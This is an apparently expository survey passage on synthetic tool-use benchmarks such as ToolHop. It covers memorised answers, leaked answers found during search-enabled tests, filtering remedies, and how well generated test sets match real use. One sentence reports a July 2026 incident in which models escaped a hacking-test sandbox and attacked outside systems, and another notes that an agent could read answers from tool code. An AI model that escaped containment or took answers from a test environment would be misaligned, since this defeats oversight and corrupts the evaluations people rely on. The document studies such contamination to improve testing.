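When ToolHop came out, models could answer fewer of its questions without tools. In the original paper, Ye and colleagues reported that 14 models averaged 19.83% without tools and 32.12% when required to use them. The best score without tools was 36.08%. Seven months later, three commercial models scored about 50% or more without tools.

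The score without tools depends on how a model answers as well as on its stored knowledge. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 13.77% to 38.89% when it reasoned before answering, although its stored knowledge was the same. ToolHop questions end in a calculation, so a model that answers immediately can fail even if it has stored every fact it needs. The January results also suggest that how a model answers matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku reasoned step by step on 64.92% of the questions and scored 36.08% without tools, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on only 8.5% and scored 27.14%. Part of the gap between GPT-4o and the newer models may therefore come from how they answer.

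Marking may widen that gap, because a long reply is more likely to contain a short stored answer by accident.

Scores without tools also depend on the set-up. For all six models that were in both the January and August runs, these scores were 2.5 to 5.4 points lower in August. Both runs used settings that remove most of the randomness, so something else must have changed. Comparing scores with and without tools is safer when both come from the same run.

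### Trouble with the tool format

Some models may do badly with ToolHop's tools because they have trouble with the format of the tool descriptions, an explanation Ye and colleagues gave in January 2025 for two older model families. Gemini 1.5 didn't support parameters that accept more than one type, such as a string or a list. Llama 3.1 couldn't write text and a tool call in the same reply, so it couldn't reason in words as it made its calls.

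The August paper doesn't test whether Gemini 2.5 has the same limitation, but its other results fit the idea. On RoTBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right tool in 49.05% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 39.72%, far below GPT-4o's 78.76%. The order reversed on τ-bench, where a model serves simulated airline and shop customers. Claude solved 50.22% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro 47.09% and GPT-4o 37.43%. Claude and Gemini can evidently use tools well, and their trouble seems to depend on how a benchmark presents the tools.

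Unhelpful tools can also lead a model to abandon an answer it knew. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports a test of six models on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with its own collection of documents. BrowseComp's questions are supposed to need long web searches. The models answered the questions without tools, and then again with a search tool after the team had removed every document that supported the right answer. On average they solved 26.1% of the questions without tools and 6.2% with the search tool. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. These scores count a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, so they are higher than single-attempt scores would be.

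Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ToolHop look similar. Even when tool use was optional, the model scored 11 points lower than it did without tools. ToolHop's lookup tools sometimes reject reasonable calls, so a model will lose points if it relies on the error message instead of an answer it could recall.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 54% without tools, so it can answer more than half of the questions without making a call. Format trouble and unhelpful tools can both explain a low score with tools, but neither explains this result. The 15-point loss is harder to interpret because it reflects both Gemini's knowledge and its difficulties with ToolHop's tools. Rewriting the tool descriptions with simple parameter types and running the same questions again would show how much of the loss comes from the format.

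### The older questions inside ToolHop

ToolHop's questions have been public in some form for years. They come from MoreHopQA (2024), which Schnitzler and colleagues built from 114 questions in HotpotQA (2018), 314 in 2WikiMultihopQA (2020) and 34 in MuSiQue (2022). Each question has two hops, and the team wrote 97 templates to extend them. For example, "What is the date of birth of the father of Louis XIV?" became a question about the date three weeks after that birth. His father, Louis XIII, was born on 27 September 1601, so the new answer is 18 October 1601.

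A model's training data could include this material in three forms: the facts in Wikipedia articles, the questions and answers that older datasets make by joining two facts, and the finished questions in MoreHopQA and ToolHop. Most developers train on large amounts of web text, which nearly always includes Wikipedia. A model that remembers the birth date can add three weeks to it without a tool.

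Schnitzler and colleagues used the templates to generate 4,487 new questions from the 462 old ones, nearly ten for each. ToolHop's 995 questions therefore come from at most 462 two-hop questions, so each pair of facts underlies at least two ToolHop questions on average. A model that knows one pair can answer several questions correctly.

Because the questions come in groups, scores are also less certain than they would be with the same number of independent questions. For a score of 50% on 995 independent questions, the margin of error is about 3 points either way. If a model always got the questions in a group either all right or all wrong, the margin would be nearer 5 points.

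The templates make it easy to test for memorised answers. The team could change "three weeks" to "five weeks" throughout and run the models again without tools. A model that calculates the answer from a learned birth date would keep its score, but one that repeats a stored answer would not. Angulo and colleagues recommend such changes, including new names and numbers, as a check for distributional contamination. The team should choose the changes before seeing any scores.

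A more common test compares a model's scores on questions about material from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. Lower scores after the cutoff suggest that the model had seen the earlier material. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, found that this test can fail when a language model writes the questions. They had a model write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers spanning 26 months, and eight models scored an average of 2.19 points higher on questions about papers from after their cutoffs.

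Fill-in-the-blank questions copied from the same papers' abstracts showed the expected drop, but of only 0.7 to 2.3 points by the main measure. The drop was 3.5 to 5.3 points on an earlier collection of mathematics papers. A model may therefore have seen the sources of generated questions even if its scores on them don't drop. ToolHop can't use this test because its facts come from datasets published by 2022, before the training cutoffs of most models that take it.

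### Practice on the same pipeline

The models that Ye and colleagues trained on their own pipeline's questions show why a run without tools isn't enough. With one training method, Qwen2.5-7B learned how to work with the tools but learned no new facts. Its ToolHop score rose from 11.36% to 44.32% with tools required and fell slightly, from 8.94% to 6.93%, without them.

Some of what the model learned may be specific to tools that GPT-4o wrote. On τ-bench, which another team wrote, its score rose only from 5.91% to 6.91%, and the whole gain came from one more airline task out of 50. A second training method produced a smaller gain on ToolHop, to 30.95%, but a larger one on τ-bench, to 11.91%.

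Other models carried over more of what they learned. Qwen3-8B, for example, gained 15 points on ToolHop and 13 on τ-bench after training with the first method. Training on questions from one pipeline can therefore teach a general skill, the habits of that pipeline's generator, or both. The only way to tell which is to test the trained model on tools from a different source.

### Answers found during the test

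A model with web access can look up the test itself. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, measured this with three search agents from Perplexity. They logged every page the agents retrieved and flagged a question if any page was a copy of the test set on Hugging Face. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert questions, about 3.4% of the questions were flagged for each agent. The rates were 1.0–1.2% on SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, and 1.9–4.2% on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions.

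One agent's accuracy was over 10 points higher on flagged HLE questions than on the others, and another's was over 20 points higher. To check whether the flagged questions were just easier, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the same questions, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. The flagged questions are 3.4% of HLE, so this lowers the overall score by about half a point, which matters only when two systems are very close.

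Copies on other sites could add to this. Limiting the search to pages from before the benchmark's release also lowered the HLE and SimpleQA scores, but the filter relied on page dates, which are sometimes missing.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leaked answers beyond Hugging Face, using a language model to judge whether a retrieved page contained the answer. They ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions that many websites copy, the agent found the answer online for 507 of 2,089 questions (24%). It got about 95% of those right and about 85% of the others. Leaving out the leaked questions would lower its score by about 2.5 points.

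Wang and colleagues estimate that leaked answers inflate the agent's score by up to 4% on a set of 149 HLE questions. That seems too high. The estimate matches the gap between the agent's score on the full set (24.83%) and its score on questions where the search returned no suspicious web address (20.78%), but a suspicious address often doesn't lead to an answer. The agent found a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions. Even if it would have failed all three without the leaks, they would inflate its score by only 2 percentage points.

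A high leakage rate can also have almost no effect on the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. But it scored 97% without web search, compared with 99% with it.

Developers have begun to correct for this. Anthropic found 11 cases in which Claude Opus 4.6, running as a team of agents, had reached a BrowseComp answer in an unintended way. When Anthropic reran those questions with the leaks blocked, eight answers were still correct. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

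On these hard sets, leaked copies added at most about 2 points, while models could answer a large share of the questions from memory alone. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that models solved an average of 38.9% of questions without tools across four tests meant to require search or other tools, again counting a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeds.

ToolHop's own tools don't search the web, so this route is open only if a tester adds a search tool. A coding agent with access to the tester's files has an easier route, because the Python code of inventor_lookup contains the name Herbert Akroyd Stuart. Angulo and colleagues classify answers left in the test environment as the mildest level of acquired contamination, and an agent breaking out of the environment as the most serious. They describe a July 2026 incident in which models escaped the sandbox of a hacking test and attacked outside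 systems. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key.

### What each remedy costs

The easiest remedy is to also report each model's score without tools, which takes one more run per model and no new questions. That run should allow the model to reason, since Qwen3-32B would otherwise have seemed to know far less than it did. The model's accuracy with tools on the questions it failed without them is more useful, because it removes most of the benefit of memory. A team can't detect hints in tool names from either figure, but it can check for them by showing the model the tool descriptions and blocking the calls.

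Some teams go further and drop every question that a model solves without tools. The result depends on which model does the filtering. If GPT-4o had filtered ToolHop, 806 questions would remain, and Claude Sonnet 4 could still answer at least 363 of them (45%) without tools. If Claude had filtered it, 443 would remain. Claude couldn't answer any of these from memory but another model might answer some, so comparing models on that set would be unfair to Claude.

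Filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Such a question is nearly always kept, because a model that answers it correctly doesn't match the reference. If 50 of ToolHop's 995 questions had wrong references, they would be 5% of the full set but about 11% of the 443 left after Claude's filtering.

When questions are about invented people and companies, models without tools score no better than guessing. Invented facts also avoid conflicts with what a model remembers. However, they make the questions less realistic, and they stay unknown only until somebody publishes the question set.

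Generating questions at test time solves that problem. FuncBenchGen, from Megagon Labs, does this with invented functions. But no person reviews the questions before the models receive them, and developers can use a public generator to make unlimited practice questions of the same kind. A team also has to give every model the same questions, or differences in difficulty will affect the ranking.

Basing questions on facts from after the training cutoff keeps them natural. *LiveBrowseComp* contains 335 questions, each depending on a fact from the 90 days before the team built the set. It excludes widely reported events and answers that could still change. All 11 models scored below 2% without tools. With search, nine of them scored 27 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 23 points lower and DeepSeek v3.2 scored 14 points lower.

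People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 30% of BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. Models therefore probably scored lower on the new questions mostly because they could no longer rely on memory. GLM 5.1 led the open models on BrowseComp with 68.0% but scored 33.9% on the new questions, behind DeepSeek v3.2, which had been last on BrowseComp.

This approach needs a lot of human work. Annotators had to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions, spending two hours on a question before giving up. They then wrote new questions and recorded every page they used. Three other people tried each question, and the team dropped it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes. Reviewers also searched for older pages that gave the same information. The process produced too few questions to rank the best models with confidence, since the top four scored between 40.0% and 43.2%.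 Annotators must repeat the work once new models train on data from those 90 days.

For tests with web access, a team can block known copies of the benchmark or give every model the same frozen collection of pages. Blocking is never complete because new copies keep appearing. Hugging Face lets owners restrict access to a dataset, but Han and colleagues point out that anyone with access can upload it again. A frozen collection can still contain the answers. Valyu, a research agent that seems to draw on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers on MedQA but had a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

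A private test set keeps the questions out of training data as long as nobody leaks them, but the facts behind them may still be in that data. A private version of ToolHop, for example, would still ask about people with Wikipedia articles. Testing a model through its developer's servers also means sending the developer the questions. And outsiders can't check a private set for errors the way Jin and colleagues checked BIRD.

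## How far synthetic test sets agree with real use

People may ask for different things than a generator does, so a test set can mislead even if its answers are correct, its marking is fair and none of its questions have leaked. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. A team deciding whether a model is ready for customers needs scores close to the ones the model would get in real use. A team choosing between models only needs the test to rank them correctly, and a team improving a model needs it to fail for the same reasons on the test as in real use.

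A set can serve one of these purposes and fail at another. Suppose three models each handle 100 real requests and 100 generated questions, with these made-up results:

| Model | Correct on real requests | Correct on generated questions | Real failures due to a missing detail | Generated failures due to a missing detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 90 | 25 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| B | 45 | 80 | 30 of 55 | 0 of 20 |
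| C | 30 | 70 | 35 of 70 | 0 of 30 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, so the team would be right to choose A. But it would expect A to fail one request in ten, when A actually fails four in ten. It also wouldn't learn that at least half of each model's failures on real requests happen when the request leaves out something the tool needs, because the generator always supplied every detail.

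### Generated questions against human-written ones

Most of the direct comparisons come from outside tool use. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two human-written reading tests. CondaQA asks what a negated statement in a passage implies, and DROP asks questions that need counting, comparing or arithmetic. After several rounds of prompt revision, one of the researchers judged 72.8% of the generated CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the generated DROP questions valid. Sixteen language-technology researchers then compared human and generated items, and in most categories they preferred the generated ones more often.

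Five models answered both versions, which included only items that had passed the validity check. The DROP columns give a score for the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. The CondaQA columns give the share of question groups in which a model answered the question correctly for all four versions of a passage.

| Model | DROP, human | DROP, generated | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated |
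|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 41.9 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 37.2 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 39.5 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 51.2 | 36.4 |

On DROP, the five models scored 21 points higher on average on the generated version than on the human one, but they ranked in the same order on both. On CondaQA, Llama went from first place on the human version to last on the generated one. The CondaQA percentages are consistent with 43 human groups and 44 generated ones, which would mean Llama solved 22 groups in one version and 16 in the other. Chance could explain much of that difference, but a team with only the generated version could not have known that the human version ranked Llama differently.

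The generated questions may be easier partly because of how they were checked. Gill and colleagues kept a generated question only if at least two of three people gave the same answer, which removes ambiguous questions and probably some hard ones. The original questions didn't go through this filter in the study. Gill and colleagues also suspect that their prompts, which led GPT-4 Turbo through the writing in small steps, made the questions more valid but less difficult.

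An earlier study, *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024), found that synthetic data can also rank models differently from the original data even when the scores are close. The study had six models generate synthetic versions of six datasets and then solve both the originals and the synthetic versions. It measured the difference in scores as a mean of squares, so the square root gives a typical gap. It compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other.

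On SNIPS, where a model assigns a request to one of 7 intents, scores on the synthetic and real test sets were nearly identical, and the rank correlation was 0.94. On ATIS, which has 17 intents about air travel, the rank correlation was also 0.94, but the typical gap in the main score was about 24 points. When the models had to mark the names in political texts, the typical gap was smaller, at about 14 points, but the rank correlation fell to 0.20. Maheshwari and colleagues calculated these figures by giving credit for partly correct names and averaging over all six generators. With six models, a few small changes in score are enough to change the ranking when the models' scores are close.

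Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, used a wider range of generators. They took 100 passages from each of 12 datasets, had models write multiple-choice questions about them, and gave the generated and human questions to 13 models. With questions pooled from five generators, the rank correlation between the 13 models' scores on the two sets was 0.91. The Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves, was 0.74. For open-ended questions, the rank correlation was lower, at 0.61.

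The results depended heavily on which model wrote the questions. All the models scored near 100% on the questions that GPT-4.1 mini wrote, and the Pearson correlation dropped to 0.28, although the rank correlation was still 0.75. Majurski and Matuszek link this to question length, because GPT-4.1 mini put so much detail into its questions that they became easier to answer.

These correlations are higher than a team should expect in practice, for two reasons. The 13 models range from one with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, and models that differ widely in ability are easy to rank. The human questions were also partly the work of a language model, which had rewritten most of them to make sense without the passage. That model, Llama 4 Maverick, was the best single generator on multiple-choice questions, but Majurski and Matuszek got nearly the same results with two other rewriting models,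 so its role in the rewriting probably explains little of its lead.

They also made new versions of six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test, from open textbooks. Scores on the two versions had a Pearson correlation of 0.78 and a rank correlation of 0.83, even though the topics of the questions didn't match. When they checked 120 of these questions by hand, 111 had completely accurate answers.

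### What people ask

Unlike users, people who write test questions try to make them clear and hard, so even human-written benchmarks differ from real use. In Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025), real search queries were shorter than generated ones and more often contained the word "what". Search systems of every type tended to score higher on the generated queries. The comparison used only 51 real and 31 generated queries, but its direction agrees with most of Gill and colleagues' results.

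*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares generated questions about a collection of documents with real questions from a survey. The generated questions ranged over the whole collection, while people wrote short phrases about a few urgent matters, such as class schedules and exam deadlines. Nearly half of the real questions needed live data or a refusal, but all the generated ones had an answer in the documents. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages scored 0.545 on the real questions and 0.233 on the generated ones.

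A test set with equal numbers of each kind of request can make accuracy look higher or lower than it is in real use. Suppose a calendar assistant answers 95% of schedule lookups correctly and 60% of requests to move a meeting. Its accuracy on a test with equal numbers of each is 77.5%. If nine in ten real requests are lookups, its accuracy in real use will be 91.5%. A team with even a rough count of real requests can adjust for this by reporting accuracy for each kind and weighting it by how often that kind occurs. Weighting can't correct for kinds of requests that the test leaves out.

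Synthetic test sets most often leave out ambiguous requests, sometimes on purpose. *If Only My CGM Could Speak* (2026) reports tool-use results for an assistant that answers questions about blood glucose readings, using 2,470 generated queries that state the time period and the user's intent in full. The best models returned the right value in about 94% of cases. Fully specified queries are a reasonable way to isolate the skill of calling tools, but a patient who asks whether last night was bad has not specified an exact period or a threshold. The 94% is therefore probably closer to an upper limit on accuracy in real use than to a forecast of it.

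### Measuring the agreement for tool calls

Synthetic tool-use items can differ from real ones in their tool calls as well as their questions, so a generated set can have natural questions but unnatural calls. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures for comparing a synthetic set with a real one, grouped under validity, fidelity and diversity.

Validity is the share of items whose stored calls or final output do what the question asks. An LLM judge decides this unless the team has a program that can check it. The judge doesn't check facts against an outside source, so an item with a false birth date can count as valid.

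Fidelity measures how closely the synthetic set resembles the real one, including its questions, calls and final outputs. Tool-usage match compares how often each tool appears. If tool f makes up a share ω(f) of the calls in the real set and ω′(f) in the synthetic one, then

tool-usage match = ½ Σ |ω(f) − ω′(f)|, summed over all tools

This is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no tools in common. The k-step planning match looks at order. For every sequence s of k − 1 calls, it compares which tool comes next in the two sets, using the same distance D:

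k-step planning match = Σ n(s) · D(ω(next tool | s), ω′(next tool | s))

Here n(s) is the weight of the sequence s in the real data. Wang and colleagues define it as a count, but their published values all lie between 0 and 1, so it must be a share. Despite their names, both measures are distances, so lower values are better.

A small example shows why a team needs both measures. Suppose the real set has ten items with two calls each. Five go from an inventor lookup to a birth date, and five go from a company lookup to a headquarters address. The synthetic set is the same except that one inventor lookup leads to an address and one company lookup leads to a birth date. Every tool still appears five times, so the tool-usage match is 0, a perfect score. But after an inventor lookup, the real set always continues with a birth date, while the synthetic set does so in four cases out of five, a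 distance of 0.2. The distance after a company lookup is also 0.2, so the 2-step planning match is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. Sampling from a tool graph can produce false links like these two.

Fidelity also includes how models score. Wang and colleagues run several agents on both sets and report the average gap in their success rates, along with what they call ranking divergence. This is Spearman's rank correlation, so a higher value is better:

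ranking divergence = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's rank on the real set and its rank on the synthetic one.

For diversity they use the Vendi score, which works out roughly how many different items a set contains. It starts from a table K of similarities between every pair of items. For tool calls, the similarity of two trajectories is 1 minus the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. If the set has m items and λ₁, …, λ_m are the eigenvalues of K/m, then

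Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

For example, one trajectory might look up an inventor, a birth date and a weekday, while another stops after the birth date. They differ by one deletion, so their similarity is 2/3. The eigenvalues are 5/6 and 1/6, which gives a score of 1.57. Two identical trajectories would score 1, and two with no tools in common would score 2.

### What SynAE found

Wang and colleagues used three existing benchmarks as their real data: 225 conversations from T1, in which an assistant recommends attractions, 200 multi-turn items from BFCL, and 260 yes-or-no planning questions from ACPBench. None of these benchmarks contains logs of real users, so the experiments show whether the measures can detect known damage to the data, but not how well a synthetic set predicts real use.

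One experiment follows a team that tries to repair a lopsided set. Wang and colleagues removed 90% of the T1 conversations about four kinds of attraction, including sport and food, which lowered the combined diversity score from 0.72 to 0.48. They then tried several ways to restore the balance:

| Set | Validity | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided set | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Keywords swapped | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
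| New items from Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| New items from Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| New items from GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

Swapping keywords changed a request for art attractions into one for sporting attractions but left the rest of the conversation unchanged, so the assistant might still ask whether the user preferred museums or concerts. These inconsistencies explain the drop in validity. GPT-4o-mini wrote new conversations that were consistent throughout and nearly as diverse as the originals. The fidelity and diversity scores each average several rescaled measures, so the size of a gap between two scores means little by itself.

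In another experiment, they masked a share of the words in each question and had a model fill the gaps. On T1, the ranking of the agents usually stayed the same. With 90% of the words masked, the 3-step planning match had drifted from 0 to 0.135, but the rank correlation was still 1, as it was at three of the four lower masking levels. On BFCL the correlation was 0.5 at every level from 10% to 90%, and on ACPBench it was 0.5 or 0.

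The evidence for stable rankings is thin. Only three agents were tested, with 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a random ordering of three agents matches a given ranking one time in six. A rank correlation of 0.5 means that two neighbouring agents swapped places. Models that differ this much in size are also easier to rank than the strong models a team would normally choose between. The judge was another small model, Mistral-7B, whose verdicts on the validity of 100 items agreed with human verdicts at a kappa of 0.61. That agreement is high enough to detect the damage from keyword swapping but too low to distinguish a score of 0.98 from one of 0.99.

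On BFCL, the agents' success rates differed by an average of 14.6 points between the two copies even with no masking, when the calls and questions were identical by every measure of similarity. At 30% masking the difference was 16.3 points, so most of it may be noise from the agents or the judge. Tool planning also changed almost as much with 10% of the words masked (0.684 on the 2-step measure) as with 90% (0.760). Llama 3.1 8B wrote the reference calls for the altered questions, and its tendencies probably caused most of the change in planning.

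A higher diversity score can also be misleading, because the wording of the questions can become more varied while their topics narrow. On T1, the Vendi score of the questions rose from 9.8 with no masking to 25.0 with 90% masking, while a separate measure of how evenly the set covers cities and types of attraction fell from 4.26 to 2.55.

Nemotron wrote two other synthetic versions of T1, and agents' measured scores on them show the same pattern as the made-up table. The temperature setting controls how random the generator's output is.

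| Set | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 100% | 63.6% | 96.0% |
| Nemotron, temperature 0.1 | 100% | 56.4% | 64.4% |
| Nemotron, temperature 0.5 | 100% | 32.0% | 29.7% |

At the lower temperature, the agents rank in the correct order, but agent 3 scores 32 points lower on the synthetic version. At the higher temperature, agents 2 and 3 also swap places. The synthetic versions were harder for these agents, whereas most generated reading questions were easier, so a team can't assume that synthetic scores are always too low or always too high.

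### The same few values

Generators also tend to reuse familiar names and numbers. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues report in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) that the currency arguments in ToolACE's data are mostly US dollars. They suspect that generated questions about shares likewise concentrate on well-known companies such as Apple. A model may remember that Apple's ticker symbol is AAPL but fail on a small company whose symbol it should have looked up, and a test made up mostly of well-known companies would miss this failure.

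Their remedy has a generator propose several values or wordings and keeps those that add most to the diversity of the items so far. To compare datasets, they drew 20 values of the same type, such as city names, from each, grouped similar ones and calculated the entropy of the groups. Their own data scored 4.32 (log₂ 20), the highest possible score, because all 20 values fell into different groups. ToolACE scored 3.40 and APIGen 3.84, equivalent to about 11 and 14 equally common groups. Repeatedly asking a model for values gave the equivalent of four or five. The comparison favours their method, which optimises this measure, but the method also did best on a compression-based measure that it did not optimise. Their questions were also more varied in wording than those of BFCL.

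Greenstein and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on equal amounts of data from ToolACE, APIGen and the new dataset. The copy trained on ToolACE scored 69.0% on APIGen's items but 46.8% on the new ones. The copy trained on APIGen scored 63.2% on ToolACE's items and 48.8% on the new ones. Variety is probably not the only reason for the lower scores on the new items, because they also offer spare tools chosen to resemble the right one. The copy trained on the new data did best on BFCL, scoring 85.2% against 77.8% and 77.1% for the other two.

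A varied test set is better for finding a model's weaknesses, but a set that matches how often users ask about each topic better predicts how the model will score in real use. If most users ask about Apple, a test that covers 20 companies equally will understate how well the model serves them.

In an Apple study, *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) trained 849 models on subsets of 458,752 generated tasks. They found that with larger training sets, adding new tools and new database contents helped more than adding tasks for the same tools. This result concerns training data and may not hold for test sets.

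### Tests written by a relative

A generated test could also favour models from the generator's own family. These models may share the generator's wrong answers, and they could benefit from familiar wording or topics.

Some models write easier questions than others. Maheshwari and colleagues therefore subtract the average score of all models on each set before comparing a model's score on its own questions with its score on other models' questions. Suppose model A scores 70% on its own questions and 62% on model B's, while B scores 64% on A's and 66% on its own. A is 3 points above the average on its own set and 2 points below it on B's, so its advantage on its own questions is 5 points.

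By this measure, the small Mixtral model had an average advantage of 6 points on its own data, and the larger one about 2. The evidence is weak for Maheshwari and colleagues' conclusion that smaller models favour their own data and larger ones do not. More than half of the small Mixtral's total advantage came from one dataset of tweets, both Llama models did slightly worse on their own data, and GPT-4o's advantage was larger than GPT-4o-mini's. The published average for Llama 3 70B (−9.5 points) seems to be the sum of its six results rather than their mean, which is −1.6.

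The strongest evidence of favouritism comes from translation. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, translate them into English and grade the translations. Each model ranked itself first. The table shows how many places, on average, a model rose in a ranking of three when it made the test itself instead of leaving it to the other two:

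| Model | Wrote the texts only | Wrote the texts and graded the translations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

Grading caused much of the bias, especially for Claude. Tool-use tests avoid this part of the bias if a program compares the results, but not if an LLM judges them. The bias from writing the texts was smaller. Xu and colleagues chose languages that the models know poorly, where each model falls back on its own repetitive phrases, and they expect little bias of this kind in English. They also found that a model writes easier texts when it also has to supply a reference translation. Gemini's error score on Bemba fell from 8.49 to 2.73. The same could happen when a model writes a tool-use question and its answer together, because it may avoid questions it can't answer.

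Tests in other areas found little or no favouritism towards models from the family that wrote the questions. *DevBench* (2026), a code-writing benchmark, used 684 items from each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Models did not do significantly better on items from their own family, and the rankings on the three sets correlated at 0.91 or more. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), four model families wrote tests in which a model has to find the sentence that doesn't belong, and no family came first on the tests it wrote. *AutoCodeBench* (2025), another coding test, was built with a DeepSeek-based pipeline that its developers expected to favour DeepSeek's models, but one of the pipeline's checking steps raised the scores of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than that of DeepSeek-V3.

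Filtering questions by whether models get them wrong can also lower the scores of related models. The grammar test *M-GATE* (2026) keeps sentences that fooled a panel of five models. Selecting items without the vote of a model family's panel member raised scores by 0.12 for Meta's models and by 0.07 for DeepSeek's and xAI's, on a scale from −1 to 1. The effect remained for Meta and DeepSeek when the panel member's own scores were left out, so its relatives had been losing points too. A tool-use test that keeps only the questions one model can't answer from memory could put that model's relatives at a similar disadvantage.

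None of these studies tested tool calls, and ToolHop's results don't settle whether a model has an advantage with tools it wrote. GPT-4o wrote ToolHop's tools, yet Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B both beat it at using them. Those models are newer, so GPT-4o may have had an advantage that was too small to keep it ahead. A proper test would have models from two or more families each write tools for the same questions, run every model on every set of tools, and compare the results with the calculation for models A and B.
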